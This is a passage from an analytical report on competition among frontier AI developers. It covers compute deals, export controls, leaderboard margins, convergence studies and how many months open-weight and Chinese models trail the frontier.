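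OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, often from companies that compete with them. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give the clearest view of these deals. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists what Anthropic must pay even if it leaves the chips idle: at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and about $45 billion to Microsoft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it also agreed a deal with SpaceX for computing power worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

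Two of the five developers in the table are therefore renting chips to a third. A company with many chips and a weaker model may earn more by renting them out than by using them itself, so chips can end up with whichever developer has the most customers. But the owner keeps some power over the developer renting them. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could put their own needs first and could learn about its plans from its orders. Google DeepMind uses only about a third of the chips its parent owns. Google could give DeepMind far more without buying any, if it was willing to take them from cloud customers and other uses.

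The ranking could soon change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations by November 2026, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from October 2026. That $70.7 billion is about three times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The $70.7 billion and $50 billion figures cover different periods and perhaps different costs, but they suggest that Anthropic is catching up.

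Commitments are a less reliable measure than chips in use, because suppliers can deliver late and a developer whose sales disappoint may be unable to pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. It plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible.

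### China and the export controls

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and with its allies it also restricts sales of the machines that make them. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States accounted for about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China for 15%.

China's own chip industry is too small to close that gap soon. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of product plans that forecast Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output is expected to grow faster than Huawei's. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. These are forecasts, and Anthropic has an interest in them because it competes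 with Chinese developers and campaigns for stricter controls.

The gap between individual companies can be larger. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But those two developers are young companies with much less revenue, and China's largest technology firms can afford far more.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. Measuring it would require knowing how many chips Chinese developers would have bought without them, and lack of money would have limited some of those purchases anyway. The most direct evidence is testimony cited by Anthropic from executives at leading Chinese developers, who name the shortage of chips as a main constraint and blame the controls for it. Developers can also get around the rules by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud, which makes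 Chinese totals hard to estimate.

In April 2026, Epoch tentatively judged that the overall gap in computing power between the United States and China had not changed much over time. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and might widen, because American companies were building data centres on an enormous scale. After that, the gap depends on China's chip industry and American policy.

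### Why high fixed costs favour a few developers

Sums this large exclude most companies from the frontier. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why the market might support only a few developers, or even one. Like Narechania and Sitaraman, they start from the high fixed cost of training and the low cost of answering a question. Training Gemini Ultra, Google's best model of 2023, took an estimated $130 million in computing alone. In late 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for every 100,000 tokens its GPT-4o model produced, probably close to the cost of producing them. The developer with the most customers can spread its training cost over more of them than its rivals can, and it can sell the same model to programmers, hospitals and travel agents.

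The number of developers that can survive depends on how fast the fixed cost of staying at the frontier grows compared with the market. Suppose customers pay $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and the fixed cost is $10 billion a year for each developer. The market can then support at most ten developers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on frontier training has roughly tripled every year. If the fixed cost triples each year and the market only doubles, there is room for six or seven developers after one year, four after two and about three after three. If both triple, there is still room for ten. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear which will grow faster.

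They also think that AI-driven research could widen a lead, and that talented researchers could reinforce it by joining the leader, because they prefer to work where they have plenty of chips and able colleagues. Customers' reluctance to switch also protects the leader.

Korinek and Vipra agree that network effects and user data give AI leaders less protection than they gave earlier internet companies. They add that if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, a company that is behind gains more from new data than the leader does.

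In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra's first draft described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that rated above the original GPT-4, which is a warning against drawing quick conclusions from a lead. Users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55% of the time, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which shows that a newcomer with enough money could still enter the market.

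Some companies dropped out of the competition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs were an important reason.

High fixed costs are a good reason to expect only a few frontier developers, but a much weaker reason to expect a single dominant model, because three companies with similar budgets can keep overtaking one another. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, about twice the $5.6 billion it spent on compute, so the market had grown enough to pay for at least one large computing fleet that did not belong to a technology giant.

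### Does the developer with the most chips have the best model?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ranked in the same order by computing power at the end of 2025 as by best ECI score in early 2026. This is weak evidence that computing power decides the lead, because the differences are so small. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that ten times the training compute adds about 15 ECI points. If training compute were proportional to the size of a company's research fleet, OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic would be worth about 2.5 points. The actual difference was two points, but each score is uncertain by several points in either direction.

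Meta is a clearer test of whether money and chips are enough to put a company ahead. Its computing power was close to Anthropic's, and it had spent heavily on Llama 4, its main family of models in 2025, but Llama 4 did not take the lead.

In December 2026 two of Anthropic's founders gave further evidence against a simple link between computing power and the lead. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic can't check this because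 its competitors keep their figures secret.

The total includes reinforcement learning, according to the discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov pointed out there that the word "most" allows exceptions, so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Kaplan's statement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's best model was cheap to train.

Kaplan also compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3. The large gains came from a change of method, reinforcement learning, which also uses compute.

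A single training run takes only a small part of a developer's computing power, according to a rough calculation. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and might reach 40% of that in practice. At that rate, all the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. A fleet of 100,000 H100s, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, would need a month. Many companies could carry out such a run if they knew exactly what to do.

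Epoch AI found that developers use most of their research and training compute for experiments rather than final training runs. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy some of the leaders' published methods. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because researchers need it to test their ideas.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the link between chips and better methods:

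software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If the pace of improvement rises with research compute to the power of 0.45, a developer with ten times the compute and the same labour would improve its methods about 2.8 times as fast. That exponent is an assumption, so the figure shows only the rough size of the effect. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra chips Anthropic would have given its faster researchers.

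Kaplan's finding is also compatible with that of Mertens and colleagues, who attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Kaplan is describing growth over time. Better methods can account for most of that growth, but they give a developer a lead only until its rivals adopt them. If every developer uses the same methods, the remaining differences between them come from compute.

### How long a tenfold deficit lasts

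Ho and colleagues estimated how fast methods improve by combining their capability scores with data on training compute. They found that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and neither gets more chips. If all new methods spread at once, the follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where

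6^t = 10, so t = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

The leader uses the same methods and keeps improving, so the follower stays 15 months behind. If the leader keeps its new methods secret and the follower finds none of its own, the follower never reaches even the leader's present level. Other assumptions give results between these two.

| How the follower's methods improve | Gain in efficiency per year | Time to reach the leader's present level |
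|---|---|---|
| All new methods spread at once | 6-fold | 15 months |
| They spread after six months | 6-fold, starting six months late | 21 months |
| They spread at once but work less well with less compute | 4-fold | 20 months |
| The follower must find its own with a tenth of the research compute | 1.9-fold | 43 months |
| It gets no new methods | None | Never |

The fourth case uses Tadepalli's formula, with the follower's methods improving 2.8 times more slowly than the leader's. The follower would then need nearly six and a half years to reach the level the leader reaches after one year, so its lag would grow from about three and a half years to almost five and a half. With secrecy, a constant disadvantage in chips can therefore produce a growing time lag.

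The third case allows for methods that save more compute in larger training runs, as the transformer does. Davidson (2026) discusses such methods in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* The fourfold yearly gain in the table is only an illustration.

If both developers also triple their compute every year, the follower needs about ten months instead of 15 to reach the leader's old level, because its own compute is growing too. Efficiency may also improve faster than Ho and colleagues estimated. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that developers catching up gain between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, which would cut the time to between ten and seven months. One critic objected that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.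 Later developers could therefore match those models with much less compute, but an efficient leader would be harder to catch.

Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about four months on average, much less than the 15 months calculated for the simplest case, even though many of their developers have around a tenth of the leaders' compute. The calculation leaves out distillation and any faster growth in the followers' compute. It is more useful for showing how much depends on secrecy than for predicting an actual lag.

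### From chips to capability

Totals also don't show how a developer divides its chips between research and customers. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025. If its fleet at the end of the year was split the same way, about 870,000 H100-equivalents went to that work. Anthropic could have matched this by giving research and training 73% of its smaller fleet. Winning more customers can slow a developer's research for a time if it has to serve them with chips that researchers were using. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that developers publish how they allocate their computing power, which would make such comparisons much more useful.

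Chip counts are more useful for ruling out a wide lead than for predicting one. A developer with very few chips can't run thousands of large experiments or serve a billion people, however good its ideas are. At the end of 2025, the differences among the largest American developers were too small to predict a wide lead for any of them. A tenfold advantage in research compute would be a much stronger sign, especially if the developer also kept its methods secret. Even then, Meta's experience with Llama 4 suggests checking how well the models themselves perform.

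## How far the best model stands above its rivals on leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks AI models by their results on the same test. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena, a website that computes Elo ratings from its visitors' votes on pairs of anonymous answers. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 chat models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, 15 points above the best model from any other developer. With that lead, it would be expected to win about 52% of votes between the two.

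### First place since GPT-4

Arena keeps old models on its leaderboard, so their current rankings and release dates show roughly when each developer had the best chat model.

| From | Developer in first place | Models | Rank in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | 307, 284 |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 268 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | New GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 | 264, 236, 168 |
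| February 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 | 158 |
| End of February 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 96 |
| Spring 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86, 76 |
| 17 November 2025 | xAI | Grok 4.1 | 60 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5 | 7, 6 |
| End of September 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | 2, 1 |

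The reconstruction is approximate, because it can miss test versions that developers later withdrew, and neighbouring ranks such as 95 and 96 are ties in practice. But it still shows that first place passed between developers about ten times in under four years, and that four developers held it.

OpenAI led for about a year after GPT-4 and for another ten months from April 2024. Since then, only Anthropic has stayed in front for more than six months. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first on 8 April 2026. IT之家's weekly summary of Arena's results, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), put Claude Fable 5 first in July, and IT之家 still had it first in early September.

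Anthropic held first place for nearly eight months, but its lead was narrow. An undated snapshot in BestHub's *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?* put Claude Opus 4.6 nine points above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July, Claude Fable 5 was 15 points above Meta's best model, and the two scores had margins of error of eight and ten points. Leads of that size mean that voters chose Anthropic's model over its closest rival only 51% or 52% of the time. The leader's margin was probably larger in 2024. Korinek and Vipra report that in November of that year users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 points.

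Larger leads can also disappear quickly. On 19 June 2026, Arena's leaderboard for building web pages ranked Claude Fable 5 first, 61 points above GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on that board, as IT之家 reported, but by 22 November it had fallen to 22nd.

### Different leaders for different tasks

In late November 2026, no single model led all the main tests. The Arena figures below come from Arena and IT之家, and the ECI figure comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

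| Test | First place | Best model from another developer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, chat | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1527 | Muse Wonder (Meta), 1512 | 15 points |
| Arena, web development | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 1824 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1769 | 55 points |
| Arena, AI agents | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 27.4% | Gemini 4 Neon (Google), 18.3% | 9.1 percentage points |
| ECI, many benchmarks combined | Anthropic and OpenAI, about 174 each | None | None |

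The agent board uses its own percentage scale, which Arena bases on signs of success or failure in real work, such as whether users download the result or express disapproval. Claude Fable 5.2's margin on that board is well outside the statistical error. In web development, the model leads by 55 points, which means it would win about 58% of votes against the second-place model. It was also 107 points above second place on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents on real programming work.

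OpenAI's rank varies the most from test to test. Its GPT-6.2 Astra was fifth in web development and seventh among agents, and OpenAI had no model in the top 15 for chat. But its best public model shared first place on the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra was also first overall on GDPx, a new test from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. However, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) described the model as bad at software engineering.

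This split already existed in early 2026, when Google led in chat and Anthropic in web development, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards*. In October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) called the frontier a three-company race. At that time, Google was first on Arena, and Anthropic was first on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis computes from a set of benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 later took first place on that index with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

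A developer that led all of these tests by a wide margin would have a strong claim to dominance. Anthropic came closest in November 2026, with clear leads in programming and agent work. Those leads may be the most important commercially, but its rivals were level or ahead on the other tasks.

### A more crowded frontier

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, tested whether the field as a whole has moved closer together, using Arena's ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They concentrated on eight categories of request that Arena had rated throughout, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each category they measured how far the leader was above the models in 10th, 20th and 50th place, and averaged the results.

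Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, its lead over the 20th by 61% and its lead over the 50th by 66%.

Part of this narrowing could happen without any rival catching up, simply because the leaderboard lists more models. If 100 models are spread evenly over 500 points, the 10th is about 45 points behind the first. With 400 models, it is about 11 points behind. Many of the extra models come from the same few companies. On 22 November 2026, the top ten consisted of six models from Anthropic, three from Google and one from Meta, so even the 10th model came from one of the top three developers.

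Raman and colleagues therefore also counted developers. The number with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points rose 1.4-fold. New companies entering the market can raise these counts, but several versions from one company can't. The study doesn't report the leader's margin over the second-best developer, which matters most for dominance. The only evidence here on that margin is its fall from about 35 points in November 2024 to 15 in November 2026, and two dates are too few to establish a trend.

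Use of AI models also became more spread out. Raman and colleagues examined 620 days of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers. They calculated the "effective number" of developers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares give an effective number of 4, but if one has 85% and the others 5% each, the number is about 1.4. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold, and the same measure for models rose 2.4-fold. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and its customers can switch models unusually easily, so they may spread their spending more than others do.

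### Do developers catch up where they are weakest?

Raman and colleagues then looked at 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For each category, they compared the new model's gain in rating with the old model's deficit to its best rival just before the change. They fitted the equation

gain = developer's usual gain in the category + typical gain in the category that quarter + β × deficit

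and found a β of 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.12. An extra 10 points of deficit thus went with 4.8 points more improvement. β was positive for ten of the 12 developers. It stayed positive when Raman and colleagues split the releases into two halves (0.50 and 0.33), looked at 2025 and 2026 separately (0.46 and 0.85), or used the second-best rival for comparison (0.49).

Random error in the ratings can look like catching up. If the votes happen to underrate an old model by ten points in mathematics, its deficit and the next model's improvement will both look ten points too large. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low measurement to be followed by a more typical one.

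Raman and colleagues checked in two ways how much noisy votes inflate β, their measure of catching up. They first used Arena's published margins of error to subtract the expected effect, which lowered β only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also divided 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models separately in each. No model can improve between two halves of the same votes, so any apparent catching up must be an error. β in this test was about 0.10, a fifth of the original estimate. The test covered only three of the eight categories and four months of 2025, but it suggests that noisy votes don't explain most of the result.

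Neither check accounts for luck in training. A developer may by chance build a model that is weaker at mathematics than its models usually are, then return to its usual level with the next one. Another result from Raman and colleagues fits this explanation. When they entered the old model's rating and the best rival's rating as separate variables, a weaker old model predicted a larger gain, but a stronger rival did not predict a better new model. Developers seem to fix their own weak spots whether or not a rival is far ahead in that category.

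The equation also compares each developer with its own average. A company that usually trails by 30 points in mathematics might narrow the gap whenever it falls 40 behind and see it widen whenever it is only 20 behind. β would be positive, yet the company would still trail by 30 points on average. The result is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than the shrinking gaps are.

Some differences lasted, so developers can become closer overall and still lead at different things. To isolate relative strengths and weaknesses, Raman and colleagues removed each developer's overall strength and each category's overall level from the ratings. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either above its own standard every quarter or below it every quarter. Google and Meta tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI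 and Anthropic were relatively strong at following instructions.

### When catching up closes the gap

The study also includes a mathematical model of this competition, in which each developer divides its spending among several capabilities and tries to win as many comparisons as possible for the cost. Raman and colleagues prove that all gaps shrink to zero if returns diminish until a unit of spending adds almost nothing to any capability, and if developers direct enough of their improvement at their deficits.

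A simple example shows why both conditions matter. A follower starts 100 points behind and each round gains points equal to half its current deficit. The table gives the gap after each round for three kinds of leader.

| Round | Leader's gains halve (20, 10, 5, 2.5) | Leader gains 20 every round | Leader's gains grow by half (20, 30, 45, 67.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
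| 2 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| 3 | 28 | 48 | 78 |
| 4 | 16 | 44 | 106 |

Although the follower is equally good at catching up in all three cases, the gap closes only if the leader's gains shrink. If the gains stay constant, the gap settles at 40 points, and if they grow, it eventually widens.

In Raman and colleagues' model, the leader's gains must fade because no developer finds it worthwhile to spend more than a fixed amount per round. But actual spending on frontier training has roughly tripled every year, according to an estimate cited by Korinek and Vipra. If ratings rise with the logarithm of spending, as they do with compute in some board games, tripling spending every year raises ratings by about the same amount each year, as in the middle column. Automated research could produce the gains in the right-hand column. The theory explains how a field can converge, but it gives little reason to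 expect this one to keep converging.

Another assumption is that a follower can improve quickly where it is far behind. Raman and colleagues note that this becomes doubtful when a follower is far behind but gets very small returns on its efforts to improve, as might happen to a developer that lacks a crucial method or enough chips.

They don't claim that leaderboards cause convergence. Developers respond to one another and to the tests at the same time, so the data can't separate the two effects. Published methods and distillation could bring models closer together even without leaderboards.

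### Scores with a maximum

On a test with a maximum score, a lead shrinks automatically as models improve. If the follower always makes twice as many errors as the leader, the gap between their scores equals the leader's error rate, which falls as the leader improves.

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 30 percentage points |
| 95% | 90% | 5 percentage points |
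| 99% | 98% | 1 percentage point |

If the leading model is right 95% of the time and the follower 90%, a customer who checks every answer would find twice as many mistakes in the follower's work. In a job of ten such tasks where one mistake ruins everything, the leader would succeed about 60% of the time and the follower about 35%.

Benaich found that by October 2026, models were approaching the maximum score within months even on benchmarks meant to challenge them for years. The lead can look much wider on a test where scores are further from the maximum. In Anthropic's own evaluations, cited by the forecasting service FutureSearch, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, compared with 57.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra.

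The ECI has no such ceiling, but the leaders are still close on it. The top three developers were two points apart in spring 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI were tied in November, after the frontier had risen by about 16 points. Ceilings exaggerate how close models are on individual tests, but they can't explain the tie on the ECI or the shrinking Elo gaps in Raman and colleagues' study, since Elo ratings have no maximum either.

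### What voters notice

Elo ratings have a different weakness, which is that voters have little reason to prefer the better model when both answer an easy question well. Suppose 5.5% of requests are difficult, and voters choose the better model nine times out of ten on those and at random on the rest. The better model then wins 52.2% of all votes, a lead of just 15 points. On the difficult requests alone, it would lead by about 380 points.

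The 5.5% is the share of requests that Arena puts in its Expert category, the hardest ones users send. Arena reports in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) that these requests separate models more sharply than its ordinary mix does.

Voters on chat leaderboards seem to miss large differences in capability. Claude Opus 4.7 is rated 1501 and Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1502, yet the ECI of Anthropic's best public model rose from 156 to about 174 in the months between them. GPT-4.5 ranks above both o3 and GPT-5, although o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Voters may care more about tone and clarity than about skills they seldom use.

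Part of the crowding that Raman and colleagues found could therefore mean that chat models have become good enough for most visitors. Their categories include mathematics and hard requests, which reduces this concern, but all the ratings come from votes on chat answers. A change in Arena's methods probably didn't cause the crowding. From May 2026, Arena also counted votes from battles inside ordinary chats, which brought in longer and harder requests and so should have widened the gaps between models.

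Measures of completed work are a useful correction, and Anthropic's lead is larger on them, but they can also understate a lead. Until the end of September 2026, one component of Arena's agent score measured only whether a model fixed its mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit for that component. Arena changed the rule because the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections and the old score didn't capture this.

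This correction removes much more of the compression for programming and agent work than for chat. The 55-point lead in web development is more than three times the lead in chat, but it is still modest. Kimi K3's success in July shows that rivals can overturn a lead of about that size within weeks.

### Tuning and missing models

Developers know how the public tests work and can train for them. Raman and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate leaderboards by rigging votes or strategically choosing which models to enter. A developer can also gain an advantage honestly by testing many versions. If it enters ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of ten points, the highest-scoring one will on average score about eight points above its true level, which is more than half of Google's lead in chat. If a developer first tested a model anonymously, Arena reduces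 this advantage by marking the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release.

Tuning can make the field look closer than it is if trailing developers do more of it than the leader. New tests give developers less time to prepare. GDPx appeared in November 2026, with 206 tasks that SemiAnalysis built with 14 specialist data suppliers. Kan and colleagues called Google's Gemini 4 Neon overrated after testing it, which would fit a model that does better in votes than on work tasks. But their test put OpenAI first overall despite a clear weakness in software engineering, while Anthropic led Arena's programming boards. The new test ranked the leaders in a different order, but none was best at everything.

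This correction can't be made for models that developers haven't released. Parekh reports that OpenAI had an unreleased model that predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, and FutureSearch notes that OpenAI's competitors also hold back stronger models. If one developer is holding back a much larger improvement than the others, the leaderboards could show a close race when that developer is already far ahead.

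## How many months open-weight and Chinese models trail

Outsiders can measure how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match each public advance, but they can't see how far ahead a private model is. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so these measurements are also rough evidence of how far China trails the United States.

### How to compute a lag

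The simplest way to measure the lag is to find the first day on which a public closed model scored as high as the open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, or about six months.

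A lag of this kind grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model is released, and then it drops. Lags on release day are therefore shorter than the average over time. If a new best open-weight model came out every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 109 days. Raschka gives release-day lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

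Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the ECI scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months under this rule, and six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright. Epoch measures the lag from the day the frontier moved past the open-weight model's level, which is later than Raschka's starting point, the day the frontier first reached that level.

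In October 2025, Epoch AI had used a somewhat different method to estimate the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.3. The rise from 3.5 months to four is too small to show that the gap widened. The lag also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

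Lags are slow to reveal a runaway leader, because they measure how long ago a closed model first reached the follower's score. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index on 3 December with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it had scored 600, Kimi's lag would still have been 93 days, because the date on which a closed model first reached 337 would be the same. A sudden jump by the leader widens the gap in points at once but adds only one day per day to the lag. The lag also doesn't show how long followers will need to match Claude Fable 5.2, which nobody can know until one of them does.

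### Public tests and private ones

Other measurements give longer lags. *How far behind are open models* combined 17 benchmarks, eight of them with private questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Epoch AI in a study listed in its *Open-weight models*.

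| Source | Tests | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | Best on each day | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | Best on each benchmark | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | Best on each benchmark | 8–10 months |
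| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, some tests private | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Much of the disagreement arises because developers could prepare for some tests and not others. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had chosen its benchmarks in advance, found it closer to GPT-5, then eight months old. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's overall ratings were 800 for V4 Pro and 1260 for GPT-5.5, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. At that gap, GPT-5.5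 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

Private tests have biases too, and some of these exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, which may have helped its models. But *How far behind are open models* speculates that the lag on real work could be even longer, because the large closed developers have more business customers to learn from. Six to ten months is probably a better guide to general ability than three or four, although most of the private-test results predate Kimi K3.

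Verdicts on Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, differed widely. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, as reported in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put it at least four months behind and more likely six, and added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the two government institutes, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

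### Why the lag is longer in hacking

On AISI's 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. But a longer lag on long tasks would be expected if the follower makes slightly more mistakes at every step.

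Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so open-weight models had since narrowed the gap. They did so before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps as quickly.

A high score on a single test is weak evidence of how far a model trails. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 got 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Two months later, Epoch combined several hacking benchmarks and placed the same model six to seven months behind the frontier. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on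 software vulnerabilities, puts open-weight models about eight months behind on benchmarks.

### The gap between the United States and China

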